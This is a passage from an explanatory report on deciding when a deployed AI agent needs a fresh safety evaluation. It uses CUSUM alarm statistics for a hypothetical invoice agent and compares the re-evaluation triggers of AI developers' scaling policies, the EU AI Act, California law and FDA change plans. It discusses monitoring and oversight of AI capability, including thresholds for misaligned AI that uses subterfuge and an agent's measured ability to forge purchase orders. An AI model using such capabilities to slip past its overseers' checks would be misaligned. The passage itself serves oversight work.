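*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))

This is also the average step after the change, so the formula divides the alarm level by the speed of the climb. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he was the first to ask which method has the shortest worst-case delay for a given mean time to false alarm. In 1971 he showed that when false alarms are very rare, no method does appreciably better than Page's.

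### The October change

Suppose the company wants false alarms to be at least 10,000 tasks apart on average, which is 200 weeks at 50 tasks a week. It sets the alarm level at ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. The table shows the delay in detecting two possible improvements, each with a chart designed for it.

| Rise in pass rate | Step after a pass | Step after a failure | Average step after the change | Delay in tasks | Delay in weeks |
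|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% to 68% | +0.159 | −0.272 | 0.0211 | 436 | 8.7 |
| 58% to 62% | +0.067 | −0.100 | 0.0033 | 2,780 | 56 |

If a saved procedure raised the agent's pass rate to 68% at the beginning of August, the company could expect the alarm around the start of October. A rise to 62% would take more than a year to detect. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the change, so an improvement 2.5 times smaller takes about six times as long to detect. Giving the agent 200 probes a week instead of 50 would quadruple the cost and cut both delays to a quarter. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about two weeks to the delay for the larger rise.

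#### How far to trust these figures

The calculation assumes that the company knows the old pass rate exactly, but the 58% comes from 200 tasks and has a 95% interval from about 51% to 65%. If the agent's true rate on the probes were 64%, the score would climb slowly from the first week, and the alarm would sound after about 47 weeks even though the agent had not changed. The company can reduce this error by running several hundred probes before it starts the chart. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) gives methods for cases where the starting distribution is only partly known.

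The company also has to guess the new rate. With a chart designed for 68%, the average step is positive only if the agent passes more than about 63% of the tasks. A lasting rise to 62% would therefore leave the score near zero, and the company might never notice it. A chart designed for 62% would also detect a rise to 68%, but in 14 weeks instead of nine. The company can run both charts on the same results, or use the method in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), which estimates the new rate from a window of recent observations.

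The formula also assumes a sudden, permanent change. Memory accumulates gradually, so the pass rate may instead rise over several months. The chart designed for 68% would hardly respond until the rate passed 63%, and the alarm would come more than nine weeks after the improvement began.

Another assumption is that the tasks are independent. Near-copies among the probes would make false alarms more frequent.

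The average number of tasks between false alarms is guaranteed to be at least 10,000, but it can be much larger. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives this average only as proportional to *e*^*b*, without the constant. A standard approximation divides *e*^*b* − *b* − 1 by the average downward step before the change, which is 0.022 here, and gives about 455,000 tasks. By the same approximation, an alarm level *b* of about 5.4 would be enough for an average of 10,000 tasks. A rise to 68% would then take about 256 tasks, or just over five weeks, to detect. Before relying on the lower level, the company should simulate the chart a few thousand times with an unchanged agent.

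Messier data can produce much longer delays than the formula suggests. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words). The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. The detector's learned score captured only about a quarter of the available information. Probe results with clear passes and failures avoid much of this loss, but a language model's scores for real invoice work probably would not.

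#### Checking every week without a false alarm

A CUSUM chart will eventually produce a false alarm. The company can instead limit the chance of ever getting one, however often it checks the results, by using the same steps but never resetting the total to zero. If it raises an alarm only when the total reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0, an unchanged agent has at most a 5% chance of ever causing one.

The test is slow to detect a change that comes late. The total falls by about 1.1 a week while the agent stays the same, so after ten such weeks it is about −11. It then has to rise 14 points at about 1.06 a week, which takes over 13 weeks. The test suits questions with a definite start, such as whether the agent has improved since a particular update. The CUSUM chart is better for open-ended monitoring, where the change could come at any time.

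Some probes award partial credit. An agent might get 14 of the 20 lines on an invoice right, and the company may not know how such scores are distributed. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) presents a method for scores that lie between fixed limits, with a guaranteed mean time to false alarm even when the exact distributions are unknown.

### Alarms that miss improvement

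Most monitoring systems raise an alarm only when an agent gets worse, which is understandable because failures cost money immediately and improvements draw no complaints. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* focuses on failures throughout. It recommends automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then stops the agent or calls in a person. It also warns that this can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. Rath's system raises an alarm when the stability index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

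A chart designed to detect a decline cannot detect an improvement, so the invoice company needs a second chart. If it designs the first for a fall from 58% to 48%, each pass subtracts 0.189 from the score and each failure adds 0.214. When the agent improves to 68%, the average step is −0.060, and the score stays even closer to zero. Running both charts roughly doubles the number of false alarms. The company can offset this by raising the alarm level from 9.2 to 9.9, which delays detection of the ten-point rise by only about 33 tasks.

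Rath's index has a different problem, because it treats any departure from early behaviour as a loss of stability. If an agent found a shorter way to match invoices with orders, the sequence of its tool calls would change and the index would fall. The index would not change if the agent became able to forge purchase orders but had no reason to do so. A fall in the index is therefore a reason to run more probes to find out whether the agent has become more capable, less capable or is just behaving differently.

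Routine work also leaves little room to measure improvement. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the agent got full marks on the typical part of the checklist in more than 90% of recordings. The company can avoid this ceiling by including probes that its agent almost always fails. Suppose the agent currently produces a convincing false purchase order in 2% of attempts. If that rate rises to 12%, *D* is 0.12 and the delay is about 77 tasks, compared with 436 for the ten-point rise from 58%. The rise from 2% is a much larger gain in ability, 1.9 log-odds instead of 0.43. Each success is also strong evidence of change because successes used to be so rare. With ten such probes a week, the company would detect the new ability in about eight weeks, even if the agent never used it on a real invoice.

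## Triggers that developers and regulators have used

The invoice company can set an alarm level for its own agent, but developers of the most capable models, and the governments that regulate them, need conditions that work for many systems. Early company policies required a new evaluation whenever a model's *effective compute* had grown by a fixed multiple. Later policies and most of the relevant laws describe the change in words, so somebody has to judge whether it has happened.

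### Effective compute

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice as much computation as the last one, using methods that need half as much computation to reach the same result. The new model's effective compute is 2 × 2 = 4 times the old one's.

Developers can't observe the efficiency of their methods directly, so they infer it from results. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvement in technique. It proposed to track this through measures such as the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss usually falls along a regular curve as compute grows. A simple version is

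*L* = *L*₀ + *c* · *C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is compute, *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *c* and *k* are constants that the developer estimates from earlier training runs. The growth in effective compute between two models is then

*K* = ((*L*_old − *L*₀) / (*L*_new − *L*₀))^(1/*k*)

If *k* is 0.05, a fourfold rise lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only 6.7%. The same fall would count as a 3.2-fold rise if *k* were 0.06 and a 5.7-fold rise if it were 0.04. Small errors in the curve can therefore affect whether a model crosses a fourfold trigger.

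Effective compute takes less work to measure than a model's capabilities, so a developer can use it to decide when to run evaluations. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task* that the company could check effective compute at every step of a training run. A member of staff has to run the evaluations and spend time eliciting the model's capabilities.

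### Steps of two, four and six

Anthropic's 2023 policy required an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, evaluators would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability, then test it with and without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

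A training run that ends at 64 times the previous model's effective compute requires six evaluations if the rule is to evaluate at every twofold increase, three if it is every fourfold increase, and two if it is every sixfold increase.

How often the steps occur over time depends on the pace of progress. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and better training algorithms added a factor of 2.8. Together that is about 11.8-fold a year, so a rise by a factor *K* takes

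*T* = ln *K* / ln 11.8 years

At that average pace, a twofold rise would take 3.4 months, a fourfold rise 6.7 months and a sixfold rise 8.7 months. A three-month deadline would come before any of these, so the multiples matter mainly when a developer makes a large jump in one training run.

Nobody seems to have derived the numbers from a level of risk. Joseph said that Anthropic's staff had "a visceral sense of how much smarter a model seems" after a jump of that size, and that the company might change the number. Google DeepMind put its sixfold step at roughly a 2- to 2.5-fold increase in model size, which fits the common practice of increasing model size and training data together, since √6 ≈ 2.4. This comparison makes the step easier to picture, but it isn't a reason to test after a sixfold increase rather than a threefold one.

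#### How the step relates to the safety buffer

The step between evaluations must fit within the *safety buffer*, the gap between the level that triggers a warning in an evaluation and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one evaluation and has grown fourfold by the next. It is still a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level, which leaves some room for training to continue while the evaluators work.

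Google DeepMind's buffer and step were both a factor of six, so dividing one by the other leaves a factor of 1, which is no spare room. Under its framework, the company was to use tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six of the critical level. Any spare room therefore depended on how much earlier than that a model passed the tests.

The buffer also works only if evaluators can tell how far a model is from the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the factor of six in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer it needed. It asked instead for informal forecasts of how much test results would rise before the next round with more training and better elicitation.

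One trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy could apply even if the model had not changed. If it became clear that Anthropic had failed to bring out a deployed model's full abilities, and that the model could pass the warning tests, the policy required the company to stop deploying it to new customers and review its existing uses. This trigger covers mistakes in the baseline, which rules based on elapsed time or compute would not reveal.

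### How Anthropic loosened its rule

The 2024 policy split the work into two stages. A preliminary assessment established whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, such as better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated.

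The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise the policy required no further testing.

The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no metric that could estimate these improvements more precisely. Anthropic lengthened the period from three months to six because the shorter one had led teams to run evaluations frequently instead of making them more thorough and improving their methods. This is a good reason if the extra time produces better tests. But an agent can change a lot in six months, and partial progress toward both conditions doesn't add up to trigger an evaluation.

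Anthropic's figures show how large that gap could be. The company estimated informally that improvements after training were worth a factor of 3 a year, so just under six months of them is worth almost √3 ≈ 1.7. If a model had also gained almost a factor of 4 from training, the total change would be close to 6.9 without either condition being met. With a three-month interval, the total would be close to 5.3. Extending the interval to six months therefore let the unmeasured change exceed the old buffer of six.

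*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts a six-month interval for now, but argues that it would be uncomfortable once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. Evaluating the final model before deployment would be safer, but it would delay releases and give laboratories a reason to rush the tests.

The 2024 policy also turned one capability threshold into a trigger. The 2023 version called for stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't justify such safeguards, and made them a "checkpoint" that calls for more evaluation. A model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A fixed trigger like this is easy to understand, but once models pass it, the developer needs another.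 By METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 already had a 50% time horizon of 4.9 hours.

#### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic's May 2025 version still included the fourfold and six-month conditions. Anthropic removed them in its February 2026 rewrite, which replaced the capability assessments with regular risk reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

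The policy gives no number for "significantly". Its changelog doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule, but in the policy Anthropic argues more generally that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also warned in 2024 that effective compute was a fairly new concept that it might replace.

A verbal trigger can cover improvements that effective compute misses, such as those from better fine-tuning, but it also gives Anthropic more room to decide that nothing significant has happened. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company, receive it afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing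 its risks with those of competitors. External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

Outsiders couldn't easily check the old rule either, because they would have needed Anthropic's internal measurements. Joseph conceded in the interview that such policies depend heavily on company insiders interpreting them in good faith. The number probably mattered most to Anthropic's own staff, who could point to it when a release was running late.

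Version 3.4 takes account of reach in its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some capacity to act alone and use subterfuge. A model could therefore cross it because someone gave the model more access. But this is a capability threshold rather than a trigger for measurement, so someone first has to notice the new access.

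### OpenAI and Google DeepMind since 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted risks into categories such as cybersecurity and model autonomy. A rise in any one category was enough to trigger the framework's commitments, even if risk fell in others. The second version, from April 2025, replaced the trigger of a twofold increase in effective compute with a judgement about whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include new agents, and changes to an existing model's deployment, such as major new features, that make the model's earlier capabilities report out of date.

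Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "scalable evaluations" as part of the new approach. Tests that take little effort to repeat make a fixed compute interval less necessary, because the developer can run them on every version.

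Google DeepMind has also moved towards triggers based on capability. An unofficial copy of version 2.0 of its framework refers to models flagged by an "alert threshold", which Google DeepMind could then assess further. The current version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (April 2026), adds Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. This trigger is more relevant to harm than a multiple of compute, but the developer has to test the model to know whether the trigger has been met.

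### Legal definitions of a modified system

The European Union's AI Act uses the term *substantial modification*, mainly for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Article 3 defines it as a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Once the high-risk rules apply, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

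This definition suits agents better than a compute rule does, because it applies to the whole system and a new purpose counts even if no test score changes. It doesn't specify how much compliance has to change. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them in advance. The documentation has to describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant, so it isn't enough to write that the system will learn from experience.

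A different test applies to companies that modify general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the AI Act's relevant compute threshold.

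An extra third raises the total to only 1.33 times the original, a much smaller increase than a fourfold step, but the guideline counts only the computation spent on the modification, not its effect. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, teaching a model to use tools brought large gains with less than 1/300 of the computation set as the guideline's limit. Adding a permission takes no training. The guideline is meant for deciding who should bear a provider's legal duties, and it would be a poor way to detect changes in capability.

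Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances through further training, new tools or more computation at run time. If a signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

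Under the code, developers should also run lighter evaluations between the full ones, at trigger points they set. These can depend on time, training compute, compute at run time, user access or affordances. Of the company and legal rules here, this one lists the most ways an agent can change, but it doesn't define "material" and applies to the model's developer rather than to a company that uses the agent.

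California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also publish how they decide whether a modification counts as substantial. They choose this trigger themselves, and readers can later compare what a company did with what it published.

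### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators faced a similar problem earlier, because makers of AI-based devices want to update them after approval. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, federal law has also allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

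The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each change. The second, the modification protocol, sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and every change must keep the device within its intended use.

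For example, the plan for a program that looks for broken wrists in X-rays might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner. The retrained version could be used only if it still detects at least 95% of fractures and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy wrists in a fixed set of images. Extending the program to broken ankles would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

Much of this carries over to the invoice agent. The company can list the changes it expects, choose the tests before it sees any results, and require a full evaluation for any other change. US law also has a counterpart to the fixed January reference. Another manufacturer that wants to show its new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. A series of small updates therefore can't move the standard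 for later devices.

The guidance also allows for automatic updates, and for copies of a device that adapt differently at different hospitals. An agent's memory works much like the second case. The plan could allow the agent to save facts about suppliers but require a clerk to approve any new procedure. It could also require a new test after a set number of approvals.

The analogy is weakest where the agent's tasks are open-ended. A fracture program gives one kind of answer, which doctors can check against a known diagnosis. An agent with email and a browser can do things that nobody thought to list, so evaluators learn little about its other abilities when it passes the planned tests. Higher accuracy on wrist fractures is nearly always welcome, but a plan for an agent also needs upper limits on some scores, such as those for forging purchase orders.

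Control over the updates differs too. The device's manufacturer usually decides when to retrain it, but the invoice company rents its model from a vendor. The plan works only if the company can keep the old version running until the new one has passed its evaluation.

### The triggers compared

In the table, the last column covers changes after an agent or model is already in use.

| Rule | What it measures | Number | Who decides | Changes after deployment |
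|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute; time | 4×; 3 months | Anthropic | Better fine-tuning and tools, through the clock |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective compute; time | 4×; 6 months | Anthropic; its scaling officer can order more tests | Existing models, through the clock |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Time; whether a model is "significantly more capable" | 3–6 months; none | Chief executive and scaling officer | In the next regular report |
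| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute | 2× | OpenAI | Not through the compute step, which applies during training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | None | Leadership, advised by an internal group | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute; fine-tuning progress | 6×; 3 months | Google DeepMind | Further fine-tuning |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned effect on compliance, or new purpose | None | Provider, subject to regulators | Yes |
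| Commission guidelines | Computation used for a modification | One third of the original | Company making the modification | Only retraining |
| EU Code of Practice | Material change to the case for safety; time | None; 6 months for the most capable models | Developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, including tools and run-time computation |
| California | New or substantially modified model | None for the modification | Developer, under its published criteria | Only changes to the model |
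| FDA change plan | Whether a change is in the plan and passes its tests | Set in each plan | FDA approves the plan; manufacturer runs the tests | Yes |

The compute rules use exact numbers but cover a narrow range of changes, while the rules that cover tools and new purposes use inexact words such as "material" and "significant". The change plan avoids this trade-off because its numbers are chosen for a specific product, but a separate plan has to be written and approved for every product.

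### Which triggers would have fired

The developers' policies don't bind the invoice company, and the EU Act doesn't list paying suppliers among its high-risk uses. The rules can still serve as models, so this section assumes that each applies directly to the invoice agent, with January's evaluation as the starting point.

| Trigger | April: new model | July: permission to pay | October: accumulated notes |
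|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold effective compute | Only if the new model is that much stronger | No | No |
| Three-month clock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six-month clock | No | Yes | No |
| Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Perhaps | No | No |
| EU substantial modification | If unplanned and it affects compliance | Yes, unless planned | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| One third of training compute | Only after very heavy retraining | No | No |
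| EU code's material change | If the gain is material | Yes | If the gain is material and somebody notices |
| Predetermined change plan | Only if the new model is unplanned or fails its tests | Yes, unless planned | If the notes go beyond the plan |

The developers designed their rules for changes like the one in April, but the invoice company would struggle to apply the compute step even to that change. Its agent passed 58% of the tasks, up from 48%. By the formula for compute-equivalent gain, that ten-point rise amounts to a fourfold increase in training compute only if a tenfold increase would have added about 17 points or fewer. The company rents its model, so it has no practical way to find out how many points a tenfold increase would have added.

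July's change does not trigger any rule based on compute or on the release of a model. It meets the EU definition because the agent's purpose has changed from proposing payments to making them. A change plan also flags it, unless the permission is on the plan's list of allowed changes. If it is, the plan should have specified a test of what the agent can do by combining the permission with its access to supplier records.

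In October, only the three-month schedule is certain to trigger an evaluation, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change. The six-month schedule triggers one in July and not again until January. However, a schedule doesn't specify what to test. If evaluators meet the October deadline by testing the vendor's model with an empty memory, they will miss the change.

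## Choosing the threshold for a new evaluation

A company that runs its own agent can borrow any of these rules, but it still has to decide how much change, or how long a wait, justifies another full evaluation. If the threshold is too low, the company pays for tests that find nothing, but if it is too high, the company keeps relying on a result that no longer describes the agent.

### Weighing the two costs

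For a single decision, the comparison is simple. The company should test now if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of a full evaluation, *q* is the probability that the agent has changed enough to make the company's last decision about it wrong, *d* is the chance that the evaluation would reveal this, and *H* is the harm that the company would then prevent.

Suppose a full evaluation costs the invoice company $10,000 and would reveal a dangerous change 80% of the time. After July, the agent could lose up to $300,000 over a weekend. If we use that loss as *H*, an evaluation is worth its cost once *q* exceeds 10,000 / (0.8 × 300,000) ≈ 4%. If only $15,000 were at stake, *q* would have to exceed 83%.

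A standing rule has to work for many such decisions. If *k* is the trigger, expressed as a multiple of the baseline, the expected cost per year is

*C* × *N*(*k*) + *H* × *M*(*k*)

where *N*(*k*) is the number of evaluations that the rule causes in a year and *M*(*k*) is the number of harmful changes that it misses. Raising the trigger lowers the first term and raises the second.

The company knows *C* and can estimate *N*(*k*) from how often the vendor releases models and how often an unchanged agent sets off a false alarm. It can put an upper limit on *H* for payments, but not for harms such as a false email about a supplier. Nobody can yet estimate *q* or *M*(*k*) well, because too few records link measured changes in agents to harm.

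For developers of the most capable models, *H* may include deaths among people who never used the model. *H* is then so much larger than *C* that, under the expression, even the smallest change warrants a test. Evaluators' time then limits how many tests the developer can run, so the developer needs another way to decide which changes to test first.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

One option is to decide first how much risk is acceptable and then work back to a level of ability. Other industries routinely set limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and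 broadly acceptable below one in a million.

For AI, Koessler and her co-authors recommend using such limits mostly indirectly. The developer, or preferably a regulator, sets a risk limit. Analysts then build a risk model of the ways a capability could lead to harm, and use it to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test for it because they can measure capability more reliably than risk.

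The invoice company can do this for forged letters. Suppose it receives five a year, the agent accepts 4% of them as genuine, and an accepted letter leads to a $100,000 loss if the agent completes all six steps of the chain. With a success rate of *γ* per step, the expected loss is

5 × 0.04 × *γ*⁶ × $100,000 = $20,000 × *γ*⁶

per year. If the company will accept $12,000, then *γ* must stay below about 0.92. April's model completes 90% of steps, for an expected loss of about $10,600, so it is just inside the limit. While a clerk still checked and scheduled every payment, the same risk limit would have allowed any value of *γ*, so the company has to recalculate the capability limit whenever the agent's reach changes.

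The limit on *γ* is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If ten forged letters arrive each year instead of five, the limit drops to 0.82, which the present agent already exceeds. Few companies know how many forged letters they receive, since the successful ones may go unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, mainly because risk is hard to estimate. They also warn that a risk limit gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates, and that setting one means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing the risk.

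Later work has tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building risk models and applies them to cyberattacks that use AI. The aim is to turn evidence such as benchmark scores, incident reports and studies of how much AI helps people into risk estimates that developers and regulators can compare with a limit.

Developers' published policies are still a long way from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 10% for how well it defines its warning levels in numbers. That developer screens models with a first set of tests before a deeper assessment, much as a trigger precedes a full evaluation. But it names only the categories of benchmarks used for screening, not the benchmarks themselves or the scores that would count as a warning. The paper argues that a cautious number is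 probably less arbitrary than a verbal standard, even while risk indicators remain poor. This is persuasive as long as the developer also publishes how it got the number, so that others can question the evidence behind it, as they can with the five letters behind the invoice company's 0.92.

### The safety margin

The trigger has to be lower than the limit, because the agent may go on improving while evaluators work. If ability doubles every *D* days and an evaluation takes *E* days, the trigger that keeps the agent below *G* times its baseline is

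*k* = *G* / 2^(*E*/*D*)

Suppose the company wants to finish an evaluation before the agent's time horizon reaches twice the baseline, and an evaluation takes six weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(1.5/4) ≈ 1.3 in those six weeks, so the company has to start the evaluation when the horizon reaches 2 / 1.3 ≈ 1.54 times the baseline.

Four months is close to METR's January estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. That estimate has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the trigger between 1.52 and 1.67. For models released since 2024, METR's estimate was 89 days, and the trigger drops further:

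| Doubling time | Time from trigger to result | Growth meanwhile | Trigger for a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 weeks | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 89 days | 6 weeks | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| 89 days | 2 weeks | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 89 days | 10 weeks | 1.72 | 1.16 |

The last row applies if the company checks the agent only once every four weeks, because the agent may pass the trigger just after a check. If the checking interval and the evaluation together take 89 days, the trigger falls to 1, which leaves no margin. The company then has to test faster or accept a higher limit.

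The company can also freeze the agent by pinning the model and stopping the agent from saving new notes during the evaluation. The agent's capabilities then don't grow while it is being evaluated, so the trigger can equal the limit. A developer in the middle of a training run can do the same by pausing the run, but this costs much more.

#### Releases that jump past the trigger

The formula assumes steady growth, but a deployed agent's model usually stays the same for months and then changes in a day. By METR's corrected figures, the time horizon was 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6, a 2.4-fold increase in one release. A company that switched from one to the other would have passed a twofold limit in a single step, so a trigger at 1.54 would have given no warning.

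Even this jump is uncertain, because Opus 4.6's horizon drops to about 7 hours without the public tasks. METR found that leaving them out usually changes a model's horizon by only 5 to 10%, so the increase on private tasks was probably about 1.5-fold, close to the trigger. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had never completed.

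*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a more general objection to safety margins. A margin works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, and nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, or whether it exists. The two might appear together if both depend on some third ability. The paper concludes that developers cannot currently justify relying on the gap. If this is right, a calculated margin is still better than none, but the company shouldn't treat an agent below the trigger as safe.

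The company should test a new model before switching to it. It shouldn't wait for someone else's measurement, since METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. After its May update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon.

### When the measurement is coarser than the trigger

A trigger of 1.54 is useful only if the company can tell whether the agent has passed it. METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower, a far wider range than the change the company wants to detect. In a January post by METR (2026) on the limits of the measure, one of its main authors admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. These values differ by a factor of almost 1.9, which is also larger than the trigger.

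The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. METR fitted Opus 4.6's results in several other reasonable ways, and the estimates of its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. A company could therefore cross the trigger, or avoid it, by changing how it fits the curve. METR also found that using the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, so the company has good reason to choose one slope in advance and use it for both versions of its agent.

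Giving both versions the same tasks removes part of the uncertainty, but METR's post describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller". METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

A paired comparison of individual tasks is more likely to detect a real improvement than a comparison of two published horizons. Suppose the invoice agent's horizon has grown 1.54-fold, the slope is 0.6 log-odds per doubling, and 44 of the agent's 200 tasks change result, as in April. The paired test would find a significant improvement about 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for a test that ignored the pairing.

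That is enough to show that the agent has improved, but not to measure the improvement precisely. April's ratio of 1.6 had a paired interval from 1.2 to 2.1, which includes values well below the trigger and slightly above the limit. So the company also has to decide in advance what to do when the result is unclear.

Lonkar's procedure for updates keeps the old version in use if the new one fails or if the evidence is inconclusive, and the log records which it was. A good rule for re-evaluation follows the same principle. The company runs a full evaluation unless the data rule out a 1.54-fold increase, meaning that the upper end of the paired interval is below 1.54.

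If 26 of the 200 tasks change result by chance, as between two runs of an unchanged agent, the threshold for a full evaluation is a net gain of nine tasks. An unchanged agent would reach that threshold in about one in 20 comparisons. An agent whose horizon had grown 1.54-fold would fall short of it in about one in 40. April's net gain of 20 tasks is well above the threshold.

### Small changes that add up

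Suppose the company tests the agent after every update and requires a full evaluation if the horizon has grown by more than 10% since the previous update. Ten updates in a row each add 8%. None of them passes the limit, but together they multiply the horizon by

1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

and the agent has more than doubled its horizon without a full evaluation.

The solution is again to use a fixed reference, in this case by comparing each new version with the agent at the last full evaluation. If each update adds 8%, the total growth is 1.47-fold after five updates and 1.59-fold after six, so the sixth passes a trigger of 1.54. Comparing with the older version also makes the change easier to detect, because a single 8% gain is smaller than the chance variation between two runs of 200 tasks, but six gains together are several times larger.

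The same thing can happen to the agent's reach. If an administrator raises the limit per payment by 8% ten times, the limit rises from $5,000 to about $10,800, and the largest weekend loss rises from $300,000 to about $648,000. Each request looks routine, so the company should compare the agent's full set of permissions and limits with those it had at the last full evaluation, rather than look only at the latest request.

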